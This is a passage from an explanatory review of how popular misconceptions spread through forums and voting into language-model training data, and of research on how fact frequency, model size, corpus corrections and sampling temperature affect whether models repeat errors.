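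Greenberg calls the result "possibly" an information cascade. The caution is justified, because many of these authors may never have heard of the critical papers and so may have had no contrary evidence to set aside. They also had other reasons to endorse the claim, since a grant application needs a strong hypothesis grounded in the published literature. And Greenberg studied how belief in the claim spread, but ran no experiment to test whether it was true. The study does establish that a claim can gain hundreds of endorsements with hardly any new evidence, among experts who are supposed to check.

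*Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes a similar pattern in 51 studies of an operation to remove cancer that has spread to the lungs, where an article that questioned the operation's effectiveness received only two citations. Greenberg also suggests that corrections spread poorly because a scientist who finds nothing has little more to write about it. The same may well be true of someone who looks for arthritis in knuckle crackers and doesn't find it.

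### From votes to false answers

Herding on votes and the repetition of factual claims would be most likely to occur together on question-and-answer sites. On Stack Overflow, a site for programmers, the person who asked a question can mark one answer as accepted, and readers vote on all of them. The first plausible answer can collect votes before a better one is posted. Later readers then see which answer is ahead, the same kind of display that made crowds perform worse in the experiment by Simoiu and colleagues. But a high score on a wrong answer doesn't prove herding, since readers may each have found the answer convincing. Some wrong answers, such as advice about old software, are also just out of date.

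None of these studies measured what proportion of a forum's false claims arose by cascade. That would be very hard to work out from the forum's archive alone. Goeree and colleagues point out that an outsider who sees people's choices but not their private signals can explain any sequence of choices as rational by assuming suitable signals. Ten posts in a row asserting that knuckle cracking causes arthritis might be one opinion copied nine times, or ten separate conclusions. To measure the proportion, researchers would have to repeat the laboratory experiments with users of a real forum, comparing those who answer alone with those who have seen earlier answers, on questions that experts had already settled.

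## How do forum claims and votes enter training data, and do corrections follow?

A wrong answer on a forum can affect a language model in two ways. Developers can include the forum's text in the pretraining corpus, so the model learns from the claim itself. They can also treat the forum's votes as a sign of quality when choosing other text or deciding which answers to reward, so the votes can shape a model that was not trained on the posts people voted on.

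### Forum text in the corpus

Forum posts are a small part of the training corpora whose contents are public. *Dolma* (Soldaini and colleagues, 2024) describes a corpus of about three trillion tokens that the Allen Institute for AI built for its early Olmo models. Reddit posts and comments make up about 89 billion of those tokens, or 2.9%. Stack Exchange, the network of question-and-answer sites that includes Stack Overflow, supplied about 5% of the Pile, a 2020 corpus from the research group EleutherAI, and 2% of the training mix for Meta's first LLaMA model in 2023.

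These figures leave out forum threads that arrived with the general web pages in each corpus, so the true shares are higher. Even at 2.9% of Dolma, Reddit supplies about twenty times as much text as Wikipedia and Wikibooks combined. Forum users may discuss a subject in hundreds of threads, while an encyclopedia needs only one article on it.

Olmo 3's main pretraining mix had no separate portion for Reddit. A later, shorter training stage used multiple-choice questions that an AI model had generated from Reddit threads. This kind of rewriting could remove useful signs of doubt. A thread in which one person repeats the arthritis claim and three others dispute it might become a question with a single "correct" answer, and the quality of that answer would depend on the model that wrote it.

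The leading commercial developers don't publish such shares, but some of them pay for access. Google agreed in early 2024 to pay Reddit $60 million a year, according to CJR's *Reddit Is Winning the AI Game* (2025). Fortune (2024) reported that Reddit made a deal with OpenAI that May on undisclosed terms, and Quartz (2026) confirms that the deal lets OpenAI train models on Reddit's content. On Reddit's earnings call of July 2026, chief executive Steve Huffman said AI companies use the site's text for training, as a search index and "to teach models how to talk". Only some of these uses could put a false claim into a model's parameters, since a model can learn a conversational tone from a thread without learning the thread's claims.

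It is unclear how long the deals will last. Reddit's annual filing for 2025 lists $143.7 million still to come from long-term contracts, mostly for content licensing, with $118.9 million due in 2026 and only $24.8 million in 2027. When asked whether Reddit might stop licensing to Google and OpenAI, Huffman said the range of outcomes was wide. The Straits Times reported in *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026) that Reddit's shares fell 21% after it announced no new agreements.

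Reddit is closing off free access to its data. It plans to end its old public data interface in March 2027 but honour existing agreements, according to MediaPost's *Reddit Ending Data-Scraping, Will Keep Existing Agreements* (2026). *Reddit, AI, and the Era of Data Silos* (ykevinzhang, 2026) also describes a move to show posts only to logged-in users. Paying companies could then train on new Reddit threads that outside researchers can't collect, which would make it harder to check whether a model's error came from a forum.

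Stack Overflow also sells licences to its archive, which it advertises beside *A look back before we look forward* (2026) as "decades of verified, technical knowledge". Programmers asked only 1,304 new questions there in July 2026, down from 207,000 in March 2014, according to Huxiu (2026), a Chinese business and technology site. An old wrong answer is probably less likely to be corrected when so few people visit with the same problem.

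### Votes as a sign of quality

OpenAI used Reddit votes to build WebText, the corpus for its 2019 model GPT-2. Radford and colleagues collected web pages linked from Reddit posts with a score, or karma, of at least 3. A post starts with one point from its author, so a page was included if its link gained two more. This gave them about 8 million documents.

That threshold is low, and given the herding that Muchnik's experiment found, a chance early upvote could decide whether a link passes it. But Radford and colleagues took karma only as a sign that people found a link "interesting, educational, or just funny", and a debunking can be all three. The threshold may have let in more corrections of the knuckle claim than assertions of it, but nobody has published a count.

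GPT-3, which gave the arthritis answer, depended even more on these votes. Brown and colleagues reported in 2020 that an enlarged WebText made up about 4% of the tokens available for training but 22% of the training mix. They also used the original WebText as an example of good writing to train a classifier that filtered other web pages. Reddit users therefore helped choose GPT-3's training text, though this doesn't show that their votes caused its answer about knuckles.

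Later corpora use votes less directly. *DataComp-LM* (2024), a project that compared ways of selecting web text, trained a small classifier to recognise good pages. Half of the good examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of AI-written instructions and replies, and half from r/ExplainLikeImFive, a Reddit forum for simple explanations. According to *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026), the developers joined each Reddit question to its top-voted answers and used random web pages as the contrasting examples. The classifier scored every page by its resemblance to the good examples, and the developers kept the highest-scoring pages.

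This filter is widely used. About 95% of the main pretraining text for OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, came from the DataComp-LM corpus. *GneissWeb* (2025), which describes another large corpus, uses the same classifier alongside one of its own.

A false claim in a popular Reddit answer does not enter the corpus merely because the classifier was trained on that answer. The classifier scores pages by their single words and pairs of neighbouring words, which mostly reveal subject and style. "Cracking your knuckles causes arthritis" and "cracking your knuckles does not cause arthritis" share most of their words, so two pages that differ only in which claim they make should score about the same. Voters would have more influence if they consistently preferred a certain style. If they rewarded simple, assured explanations over careful ones, for example, the filter would tend to fill the corpus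 with assured prose, whether or not it was true. This is speculative, and a fair test would compare the classifier with one trained on accurate answers that voters had ignored.

Votes can have a more direct effect when developers turn a base model into an assistant, because forum scores supply millions of ranked replies without paid labelers. Askell and colleagues at Anthropic did this in 2021 with Stack Exchange. They gave an answer with *v* net votes the score

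log₂(1 + *v*), rounded to a whole number,

plus one point if the person who asked the question had accepted it. The logarithm limits the damage from herding. The 25% average advantage from a random up-vote in Muchnik's experiment adds less than a third of a point before rounding. But the first vote raises an answer from 0 to 1, and so does acceptance by the asker, who is often the person in the thread least able to judge.

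The Stanford Human Preferences dataset, from 2022, contains 385,000 pairs of replies from 18 Reddit communities. An early comment can collect more votes simply because more people see it, so the dataset includes a pair only if the higher-scoring reply was posted later. This rule removes the advantage of being posted early, but not the effect of a lucky vote on the later reply or of a mistake that most voters share. If readers preferred a vivid warning about arthritis to a dull correction, a model trained on that pair would learn to favor the warning too, even if the claim appeared in the corpus no more often than its correction.

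### Do official corrections reach the corpus?

A popular error matters less if its correction always appears in the training data too. Whether it does is hard to measure for folk beliefs, because nobody withdraws them on a known date. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, studied errors that an authority had formally corrected in EU laws, Internet standards and scientific papers. None of these errors came from forum crowds, so the study tests whether corrections reach the corpus and provides little evidence about herding. Gracia preregistered each step, writing down the question, method and expected result before running it.

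The EU corrects a law by publishing a separate notice and leaving the original unchanged. EurlexResources, a dataset of EU law for training models, contains the laws as first published, and Gracia found none of the correction notices in the files he checked. He searched for 2,082 errors he could tell apart from their corrections, and 1,989 (95.5%) were still there. The figure is high mainly because of what the dataset's makers chose to collect, so it can't be generalized to the web.

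Many of the errors matter. In a random sample of 100, 46 changed the meaning, a figure, a cross-reference, the responsible authority or the scope of a rule. For example, the French text of one directive required employers to keep certain records for at least one year instead of two. Errors of scope are the most debatable, and without them the count falls to 20.

At least 124 of the 1,764 errors also appeared in FineWeb-2, a large corpus of web pages, and 113 of those had spread to sites outside the EU's own. Gracia estimated that peS2o, the collection of scientific papers used in Dolma, contained about 12,200 retracted papers, roughly one in three of those he searched for. In a sample of 145, he found no mention of the retraction for 115 (79%). Not all of these papers make false claims. Retraction notices often list several reasons, and those for 27% of the matched papers cited errors or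 unreliable results, while those for 11% cited plagiarism, which doesn't indicate whether the findings are true.

Gracia then asked five models from Mistral, Meta and Alibaba 59 questions whose answers differ between the original and corrected laws, without giving them any documents to consult. Of the 295 answers, 167 gave neither version. Of the 127 that gave one of the two, 57 (45%) gave the erroneous version, with a range of 31–60% after allowing for several answers to the same question. Only one answer said that the model didn't know.

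The 45% error rate is close to what guessing between the two versions would produce, so it is weak evidence that the models learned the errors because they were common. If the models had learned mainly from text like EurlexResources and followed the more common wording, they should have been wrong far more often. The test also had no comparison questions about passages that had never needed correction, so it is hard to tell how well these models know EU law.

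A further test suggests that the models couldn't tell which version applied. When Gracia showed them both passages and asked them to choose, they picked the corrected one 53% of the time, and the four larger models mostly picked whichever came second. When he labelled each passage as the original or the correction, with its date, those four chose the corrected one 99–100% of the time. This test was easy because the label almost gives away the answer, and it shows the effect of a label in the prompt, not in training text.

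The most direct test of the link between training data and model errors found no evidence for it. Gracia compared a model trained on a legal corpus that includes EurlexResources with the general model it was built from. He predicted that the legal model would prefer the wrong wording at least 5 percentage points more often. Over 1,602 pairs of passages, the legal model preferred the wrong wording 53.0% of the time and the general model 54.6%, a difference within chance. Gracia therefore has not traced the other five models' wrong answers to any of the datasets he searched.

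Six of Gracia's control checks failed. In one, the first check of the search rule behind the 95.5% figure, the rule got 24 of 30 cases right. He changed the rule and it got all 30 right on a new sample, but he had not preregistered the change. A single AI model, Claude, did the reading, wrote the questions and judged the answers. The only person to review any of this was a law student, who checked selected examples. Gracia also co-founded Loxyn, which develops the measuring tool and sells in the same field, business knowledge software. He reports all of these problems himself. The findings about what the datasets contain are easier to trust than those about the models, because anyone can repeat the searches.

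### Searching a corpus for a myth

Researchers can count how often a phrase appears in an open corpus with the search engine described in *Infini-gram* (2024). Its index, called a suffix array, lists every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. This puts all copies of "knuckle cracking causes arthritis" next to one another. The program finds the first and last copies by repeatedly halving the range it searches, which takes about 40 steps each for a trillion positions, and subtracts their places in the list to get the count.

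Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built *OLMoTrace* for the Allen Institute's open models. It looks for long stretches of a model's answer that appear word for word in the training text, and shows the user the documents that contain them. A match shows that the model could have learned the wording from a document, but not that the document caused the answer.

Searching for exact matches misses claims that have been reworded. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace, which relies on exact matching, on computer code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well with fragments of 7 tokens but fell well behind another method on fragments longer than 15 tokens, because each new name broke the match. A search for one sentence about knuckles would likewise miss most versions of the belief.

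There is no known published count of how often a pretraining corpus asserts a folk myth compared with how often it debunks it. Searching for the myth's wording would not be enough, because debunkings contain it too. For the claim that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, researchers could find every passage that mentions both knuckles and arthritis, draw 400 at random, and have people label each as asserting, denying or merely mentioning the claim. This would estimate the share of each kind to within about 5 percentage points, which is enough to tell whether assertions outnumber denials unless the two are nearly equal.

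Gracia's work on Internet standards comes closest to showing whether corrections follow. He found 60 errors that websites were still copying after someone had reported them, and the corrected wording appeared on a later page for only two of them. But he started from errors known to be in circulation, which makes corrections look rarer than they would in a fair sample. Under a stricter rule about dates, only two of the 60 errors counted.

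### When models write the forum

Models also add to the text that later models learn from. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?*, ran a detector over posts from January 2022 to October 2024. The share it labeled AI-written rose from 2% to 39% on Quora, a question-and-answer site, but only from 1.3% to 2.5% on Reddit. The starting figures predate ChatGPT, so they are probably mostly false alarms. The true rise on Reddit by October 2024 may have been about one post in a hundred.

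AI-written pages are more common on the wider web. In 2025 the marketing firm Graphite sampled 65,000 English-language articles from Common Crawl, the public archive that supplied most of Dolma, and classified about half of the newest ones as mainly AI-written. Developers remove most of what they download, so these articles won't necessarily enter a training corpus. However, the DataComp-LM filter selects pages that resemble AI-written replies, so it may well favour AI-written articles.

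Neither study checked whether the text was true, so neither shows that popular errors are multiplying. The risk is that a model's answer, once posted, looks like one more person's opinion. If a thousand people ask an assistant about their knuckles and post its reply, a later corpus will contain a thousand statements that rest on no new evidence.

Stack Overflow has deliberately collected such text since June 2026, when it began letting AI coding agents search a shared store of solutions and add their own, as Tech Times reported in *Stack Overflow for Agents Enters Beta* (2026). Several agents verify each contribution, which is tied to the reputation of a human account. Verification works best when the agents can run the code and see whether it fails. Agents built on the same model could make correlated errors and so agree on a wrong answer.

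## Does repetition decide which facts a model recalls?

Language models recall a fact more reliably when their training text repeats it, and experiments that alter the text show that repetition is part of the cause. Model size and variety of wording also matter, and in some recent models the effect of repetition is hard to detect. These findings support the fourth link of the chain, in which a model prefers a claim to its correction, only indirectly, because nearly all of them concern true facts.

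### Counting a fact

Researchers usually estimate how often a corpus states a fact, such as that Dante was born in Florence, by counting the documents that mention both the subject (Dante) and the object (Florence), whatever the wording. This count is called the fact frequency. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted with software that recognises names and treats "City of Florence" and "Florence" as the same place. The method is rough, since only 33% of the 300 matching documents they read contained enough to answer a question about the fact. Another 27% contained something relevant, and the rest did not help.

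Even so, the counts predicted which questions a model could answer. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, got 25% of quiz questions right when about 10 documents matched and over 55% when about 10,000 did. The counts also agreed closely across five corpora, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. An open corpus may therefore give a fair idea of which facts are common in a private one.

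In *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022), Mallen and colleagues used a measure that is easier to obtain: how many people view the subject's Wikipedia page. On the 4,000 least popular of their 14,000 questions, a model with 6 billion parameters scored 15%, and the far larger GPT-3 scored only 19%. Larger models outperformed smaller ones mainly on popular subjects.

*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest correlation between repetition and recall. The researchers asked an early Olmo model about 1,197 facts in 12 languages and counted how often each fact appeared in Dolma, the corpus the model was trained on. The correlation between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and the chance of correct recall was 0.93. Because the scale is logarithmic, going from 10 documents to 100 helps about as much as going from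 1,000 to 10,000.

Frequency was a weaker predictor of whether the model would recall an individual fact. For English, the best cut-off was 108 documents. Predicting that the model would recall facts above this cut-off and miss those below it was right 82% of the time. But the model recalled roughly 80% of the English facts, so predicting success every time would have been nearly as accurate.

The model also recalled some facts that were rare in Arabic or Catalan text, for example. Liu and colleagues attribute most of these cases to the same facts being common in English. A popular error in English might also appear in the model's answers in a language in which few people had written it. However, the transfer of facts they observed was limited and mostly involved names, such as those of continents and religions.

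### From correlation to cause

Rare facts could be harder for reasons other than repetition. To check this, Kandpal and colleagues looked at people's answers to similar questions and found that they were most accurate on the rare ones. But these people had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them, so the comparison shows only that the questions weren't confusing in themselves.

Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, tried to estimate the causal effect without retraining any models. They studied BERT and similar models, which fill in a missing word, and compared the word that appeared most often with a subject to the runner-up, adjusting for how often each appeared. If a word appeared most often with the subject, that made BERT's smaller version about 18.5 percentage points more likely to choose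 it. The estimate assumes that the researchers accounted for everything that affects both the counts and the answers, which they acknowledge nobody can test.

Retraining a model on altered text gives more convincing evidence. Kandpal and colleagues trained one model with 4.8 billion parameters on a full corpus and another on the same corpus without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had many relevant documents in the full corpus, and hardly at all on those that had few. The deletions removed about 30% of the corpus and shortened training by the same proportion, which made the second model slightly worse in general.

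Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) ran a more targeted experiment in *Rewriting History*. They identified facts that OLMo 2 had just learned early in its training, went back a few hundred steps, and replaced the documents that mentioned both the subject and the object of one of these facts. Then they repeated that stretch of training. The model learned fewer of the target facts, while its accuracy on other facts barely changed. Moving such documents earlier in training made the model learn the facts sooner.

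But even without those documents, accuracy stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above the score the model would get by always giving the most common answer to that type of question. Accuracy fell to that level only when the researchers replaced every document that mentioned *either* the subject or the object, which was 17–44% of the text. The model may have remembered earlier documents or pieced the fact together from several sources.

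Another of their tests is closer to the knuckle claim, which isn't a pair of names like Dante and Florence. They used a keyword search to find documents relevant to multiple-choice science questions and replaced those documents. The smaller OLMo 2 model's accuracy on the target questions fell from 90% to 48%, while always choosing the most common option would have scored 25%. Training text therefore affects what a model learns about general science, at least early in training.

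### How frequency and model size combine

In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked the 8,913 references the models produced. They scored each one from 0 to 1 for how closely it matched a real work and how relevant it was. The researchers couldn't see the models' training data, so they estimated how often each topic appeared in it from the number of works on that topic in OpenAlex, a catalogue of research.

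For 16 models with known sizes and a standard design, they fitted the formula

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ *P* + 0.46 log₁₀ *S* − 5.19),

where *P* is the number of parameters in billions and *S* is the number of works on the topic. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. It is nearly flat at both ends, so extra size or repetition makes most difference to facts that a model half knows.

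For a model with 8 billion parameters, the formula gives a score of 0.26 on climate change, which has about 1.2 million works, and 0.04 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32. At 405 billion parameters, the scores are 0.81 and 0.35. Frequency matters, but a tenfold increase in model size, an ordinary difference between models, raises the score more than a thousandfold increase in the number of works.

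Model size and frequency together explain 60% of the variation in quality across the 16 models. Size alone explains 42%, and frequency adds 18 percentage points. Within single model families, the two explain 74–94%, but each of those fits uses only three to six models, so they are weaker evidence than they appear.

Smith and colleagues explain the curve in terms of signal and noise. A model has to store more facts than it has separate internal directions, so the facts overlap, which is called superposition. Retrieving one fact also picks up faint traces of others. If the directions are nearly random, the typical overlap between two facts is about 1/√*N*, where *N* is the number of dimensions. This is 0.1 for 100 dimensions and 0.01 for 10,000. Repeating a fact strengthens its signal, and using a larger model lowers the noise. The model recalls the fact once its signal rises above the noise.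 The researchers present this as motivation for the formula and don't claim to have derived it.

The answers fit this account reasonably well. The correct references from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion version, so the larger model recalled more of the less-cited literature. The smallest Llama repeated a few familiar works, and eight of its nine political science references were Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy* with different publication years.

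A topic with more works also offers more correct answers, which could explain part of the frequency effect without any repetition. The study is correlational, and one of its authors co-founded the company whose software checked the references. The other authors tested the software against human judgements and found that it never classified a fabricated reference as real.

Frequency may matter less as models improve. The relationship almost vanished for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which had the best overall score, although it still scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural school dropout. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tested 13 models and found that the strongest had stored over 95% of the Wikipedia facts tested. Their remaining errors were mostly failures to retrieve a stored fact, and were concentrated among rare facts and questions that reversed the usual order, for example by asking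 who was born in Florence instead of where Dante was born. Letting a model reason before answering helped.

*Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) tested how firmly models hold on to what they have learned. The researchers told 31 models something false, such as that the capital of Poland is London, and then asked for the capital. Seventeen of the models still gave the right answer more often for countries whose names are common in text. In the two largest Qwen3 models, how common the name was made no difference. Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens of training data may have been enough to fix even rare facts firmly, or the word counts, which came from other text, may not match that data. Rewording the question, however, changed the share of remembered answers in one of these two models by as much as 95 percentage points.

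### When a frequent word displaces the right answer

Repetition can also cause errors. Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, describe a co-occurrence bias, the tendency of a model to answer with a word that often appears with the subject instead of the correct word. When they asked GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, who owns Bell Labs, it answered Google. Google appeared with Bell Labs in 5,167 documents of the training corpus, while the correct answer, Nokia, appeared with it in 1,744.

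In 38% of GPT-J's wrong answers, the word it chose had appeared with the subject more often than the right one. For the rarest facts the share was 95%, but that is almost inevitable, because when the right answer hardly ever appears with the subject, nearly any wrong answer will have appeared with it more often. Better evidence is that the wrong answers given for these facts appeared, on average, in 26% of the documents that mentioned the subject, compared with 1% for the right answers. The model was choosing words that often appear with the subject, as the bias predicts.

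A model can produce the false claim that Google owns Bell Labs even if nobody has written it. *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) showed that models trained only on true statements can still combine them into false ones, an effect the paper calls knowledge overshadowing. For example, a model asked for a famous singer in North Korea may answer Kim Jong Un, because "North Korea" influences the answer more than "singer" does.

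Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, then measured the effect with artificial data. They trained models on pairs of similar statements with different endings, and made one kind between 2 and 100 times as common as the other. The error rate was the chance that a model gave the common ending where the rare one was correct, divided by the chance that it gave the common ending where that was correct. It followed

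*R* = α log(*P*/*P*₀),

where *P* is now the ratio of common to rare statements and α and *P*₀ are constants. Each doubling of the ratio therefore adds the same amount to the error rate. Errors also increased when the two statements shared more of their wording.

Larger models made more of these errors, which seems to contradict Smith and colleagues' finding that size improves recall. But they tested whether a model could produce any real reference on a topic, while the overshadowing test measured whether it could keep two nearly identical prompts apart. Models trained on small sets of random tokens may also behave differently from models trained on the web.

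These errors make inherited ones harder to identify. Arthritis is a disease of the joints, so many true sentences link joints to arthritis. A model could learn from those sentences to connect knuckle cracking with arthritis, even if nobody had ever claimed that one causes the other. Its answer would look like an inherited error, but removing the myth from the corpus wouldn't correct the answer.

Corrections could even strengthen the myth if a model learned only which words appear together, because a debunking mentions both knuckles and arthritis. Elazar and colleagues describe a BERT-type model that completed "Paris is not the capital of" with "France". Such models are much weaker than today's assistants, so this isn't a prediction about current systems.

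### Copies and paraphrases

Varied wording helps a model use a fact as well as recall it in new sentences. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) compared training on a repeated statement with training on restatements, questions and implications. Models that had seen only the repeated statement did much worse at applying the fact, combining it with others or reasoning about what would follow if it were different. Varied wording helped even when the training text contained no worked applications of the fact.

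*Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (2024) suggests that plain statements let a model succeed by learning that two words go together, whereas text that only implies the fact forces it to learn the relation between them. The researchers found the two kinds of learning in different layers of the network. When they reset the upper layers, which held the word associations, the model learned the fact better.

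The timing of repetition also matters. *Facts in Stats* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers inserted invented facts during pretraining. Each encounter with a fact slightly raised the probability the model assigned to it, but the gain faded unless the fact appeared again.

In ordinary text, a frequent fact usually comes in many wordings and keeps reappearing, so the correlational studies can't show how much of the benefit comes from the count itself. This matters for folk beliefs because deduplication removes exact copies but leaves most retellings, which models learn from more effectively.

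### True facts and popular errors

Most of these studies count how often true facts appear. They show that repetition helps a model learn a fact, but not that a model will recall a frequently repeated falsehood over a rarer truth. With a popular error, the model may have trained on plenty of text giving each answer.

In a corpus of trillions of tokens, the knuckle claim and its correction probably each appear in well over 108 documents, the cut-off for English facts in the Olmo study. If that cut-off applies to medical claims at all, a model should be able to recall both. But we can't predict from frequency studies of true facts which one it will give as its answer.

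## When sources disagree, does training favour the truth or the majority?

Training mostly favours the majority. A model can still outperform the people it learned from, because their mistakes may differ while their correct answers agree. This advantage disappears if many writers make the same mistake, as they do after an information cascade. The evidence comes mainly from small models and artificial text, where researchers can control how often each answer appears.

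### A vote among experts

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, worked out when a model can do better than everyone who wrote its training data. They imagine several experts who answer the same questions equally often. A model that minimises the cross-entropy loss learns the average of the experts' probabilities. Sampling its answers from that average is the same as picking a random expert for each question, so its average score is the average of theirs and can't beat the best expert's.

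A setting called temperature, written τ, changes this. It sharpens or flattens a model's probabilities before the model chooses its next token. If the model gives answer *i* the probability *p*ᵢ, the chance that it produces this answer at temperature τ is

*p*ᵢ^(1/τ) / Σⱼ *p*ⱼ^(1/τ),

where the sum runs over all the possible answers. At τ = 1 the probabilities stay as they are. As τ approaches zero, the most probable answer takes everything, and the model always gives the answer that would have won a vote among the experts. Zhang and colleagues proved that a low enough temperature lets the model beat every expert if, and only if, the winner of this vote does so.

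The researchers tested the theory on chess. They trained models with 50 million parameters on records of human games from the site Lichess, leaving out players rated above a certain limit. The training data contained only moves and results, not the board or the rules. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached ratings of around 1500. At higher temperatures, they lost this advantage over the players in their training data.

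Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. A weak player may play reasonably until one blunder, and different players blunder in different ways, so the good move is often the most common one. For the model limited to players rated 1000, the lower temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, and by more than 5 in some positions.

A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not play above that rating. Zhang and colleagues think this is because the players' moves lacked variety, and in common positions the moves did vary less as the rating limit rose. Someone rated 1000 may play like a 1500 player who makes random slips, but the same may not be true of someone rated 1500 compared with a 2000 player. Presumably better players' mistakes are more often shared.

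### Many wrong answers or one

Suppose 40% of the texts that answer a question are right, the rest share one mistake, and a model has learned these proportions exactly. Sampling at a temperature of 0.1 raises each probability to the tenth power.

If the other 60% of texts are split equally among six wrong answers, each has a probability of 10%. The right answer is four times as probable as any of them, and four to the tenth power is about a million, so the model is wrong only about six times in a million.

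If the other 60% all give the same wrong answer, that answer is 1.5 times as probable as the right one. Raised to the tenth power, that ratio is about 58, so the model is wrong about 98% of the time.

At a temperature of 1, the model would be right 40% of the time in both cases. Lowering the temperature removes nearly all the errors in the first case and nearly all the correct answers in the second. (The proofs in *Transcendence* use a slightly different formula, which would make the model right 77% of the time in the first case and wrong 88% of the time in the second. The two formulas agree as the temperature approaches zero.)

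The true answer can therefore be the most likely one even if well under half of the texts give it, as long as the rest are split among different wrong answers. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so the errors can't be split. With the invented 70–30 split in favour of the knuckle claim, a model that has learned the proportions gives the false answer 99.98% of the time at a temperature of 0.1.

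Real text is less neat, partly because temperature acts on each token, not on whole answers. If people word a common claim in many ways and a rarer claim always the same way, the rarer claim can have the more likely first token.

### When people write about what they know

A model won't necessarily adopt a common misconception if the people who hold it seldom write about the subject. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes "skill selection", in which a model learns each subject mainly from the people who understand it, and distinguishes it from "skill denoising", the paper's term for the vote among experts.

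One study used simulated experts who wrote about invented people and places. In its denoising test, each of 100 experts knew only 20% of the facts and made separate errors about the rest. After training on their writing, GPT-2, a small model, answered more than 80% of the questions correctly at temperature 0. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert.

But Abreu and colleagues point out that people outside a field often share misconceptions about it, so a majority vote can't always be relied on. For the selection test, they divided the facts into 5,000 subjects and varied how closely the experts kept to the subjects they knew. An expert who was right about a subject with probability *s* wrote down a fact from it with probability

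α*s* + (1 − α).

At α = 1, someone who is right about a subject 1% of the time writes down only 1% of the facts they could have included, compared with about 21% at α = 0.8. With enough experts and α close to 1, the model reached nearly perfect accuracy, even when each expert knew only 1% of all the facts.

This offers only limited reassurance about popular errors, because the simulation corrupted each expert's facts separately. It didn't test what happens when everyone outside a field gives the same wrong answer. In that case, the correct answer would be more common only if the people who know the subject wrote more about it than everyone else combined. That may well happen with specialised topics such as contract law. It is less likely with knuckle cracking, because people without medical training feel qualified to write about it.

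### Measuring a preference for the truth

The voting theory assumes that a model just learns the proportions in its text, but training might also favour correct answers. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this by training models from scratch on mathematical problems that appeared with both correct and incorrect answers. He published the work in March 2026 and later withdrew several of its claims in a revision.

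His main corpus contained 5,000 problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version the errors were random slips. In another, all the errors for a given type of problem came from a single false rule, such as treating *a*(*b* + *c*) as *ab* + *c*. The expression 3(2*x* + 5) − 4*x* simplifies to 2*x* + 15. A random slip might give 2*x* + 11, while the false rule always gives 2*x* + 5.

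The usual way to measure a model's preference is to compare the probability of the correct solution with that of one wrong solution. This comparison is unfair when there are many ways to go wrong. Suppose there are 12 possible errors and a model with no preference gives 50% to the correct solution and about 4% to each wrong one. The correct solution wins every comparison, although the model has only reproduced the proportions in the corpus. Krestnikov therefore added up the probabilities of all the wrong solutions that his program could have generated and calculated

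share = *P*(correct) / (*P*(correct) + Σ *P*(wrong)).

A share of 50% means that the model has no preference.

Against random errors, the correct solution had a share of 59.0% in a model with 86 million parameters, and 59.4% in a repeat of the test on a separate corpus. The usual comparison made the same preference look much stronger, because the correct solution won 87.4% of pairs. Against the single false rule, the correct solution had no advantage, with a share of 48.8%. The false solutions were slightly shorter, which makes them more probable, but the correct solution's share was still only 49.3% among solutions of equal length.

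Results from smaller models are harder to interpret. With 3.5 million parameters, the correct solution's share against random errors was only 18.6%, but models this small assign some probability to answers that never appeared in their training data. Even when Krestnikov trained one only on correct solutions, a similar measure gave 64% instead of nearly 100%. On the separate corpus, the preference for correct solutions appeared at 12 million parameters.

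Larger models, with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, showed the same contrast. The correct solution's share was 54.5–56.8% against random errors and 49.3–50.7% against the false rule. The preference for the truth did not appear to grow with size, though even the largest of these models is tiny by current standards, and Krestnikov trained them only briefly.

A modest preference can still matter if the model always picks the most probable token. With this setting, the 86-million-parameter model solved 52.8% of problems after training with random errors and 35.5% after training with consistent ones. Part of the gap may come from the setting itself, since random errors split the probability among different wrong solutions, so the correct one can come out on top even if training gives it no extra probability.

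The correct solution also kept its advantage when random errors outnumbered it. With four wrong solutions for every right one, a model without a preference would give the correct solution 20%, but the 86-million-parameter model gave it 36%.

When the errors were consistent, models favoured the more common answer. The smallest models preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs when the false rule supplied 60% of the solutions, and in 90% of pairs when it supplied 80%. Comparing pairs is fair here because each problem has only one wrong solution.

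A model that had learned a 60–40 split exactly would give the false solution a 60% probability in every pair, and so would always prefer it. The small models followed the majority less consistently than this, so these figures don't mean that they exaggerated it.

### The compression claim and what replaced it

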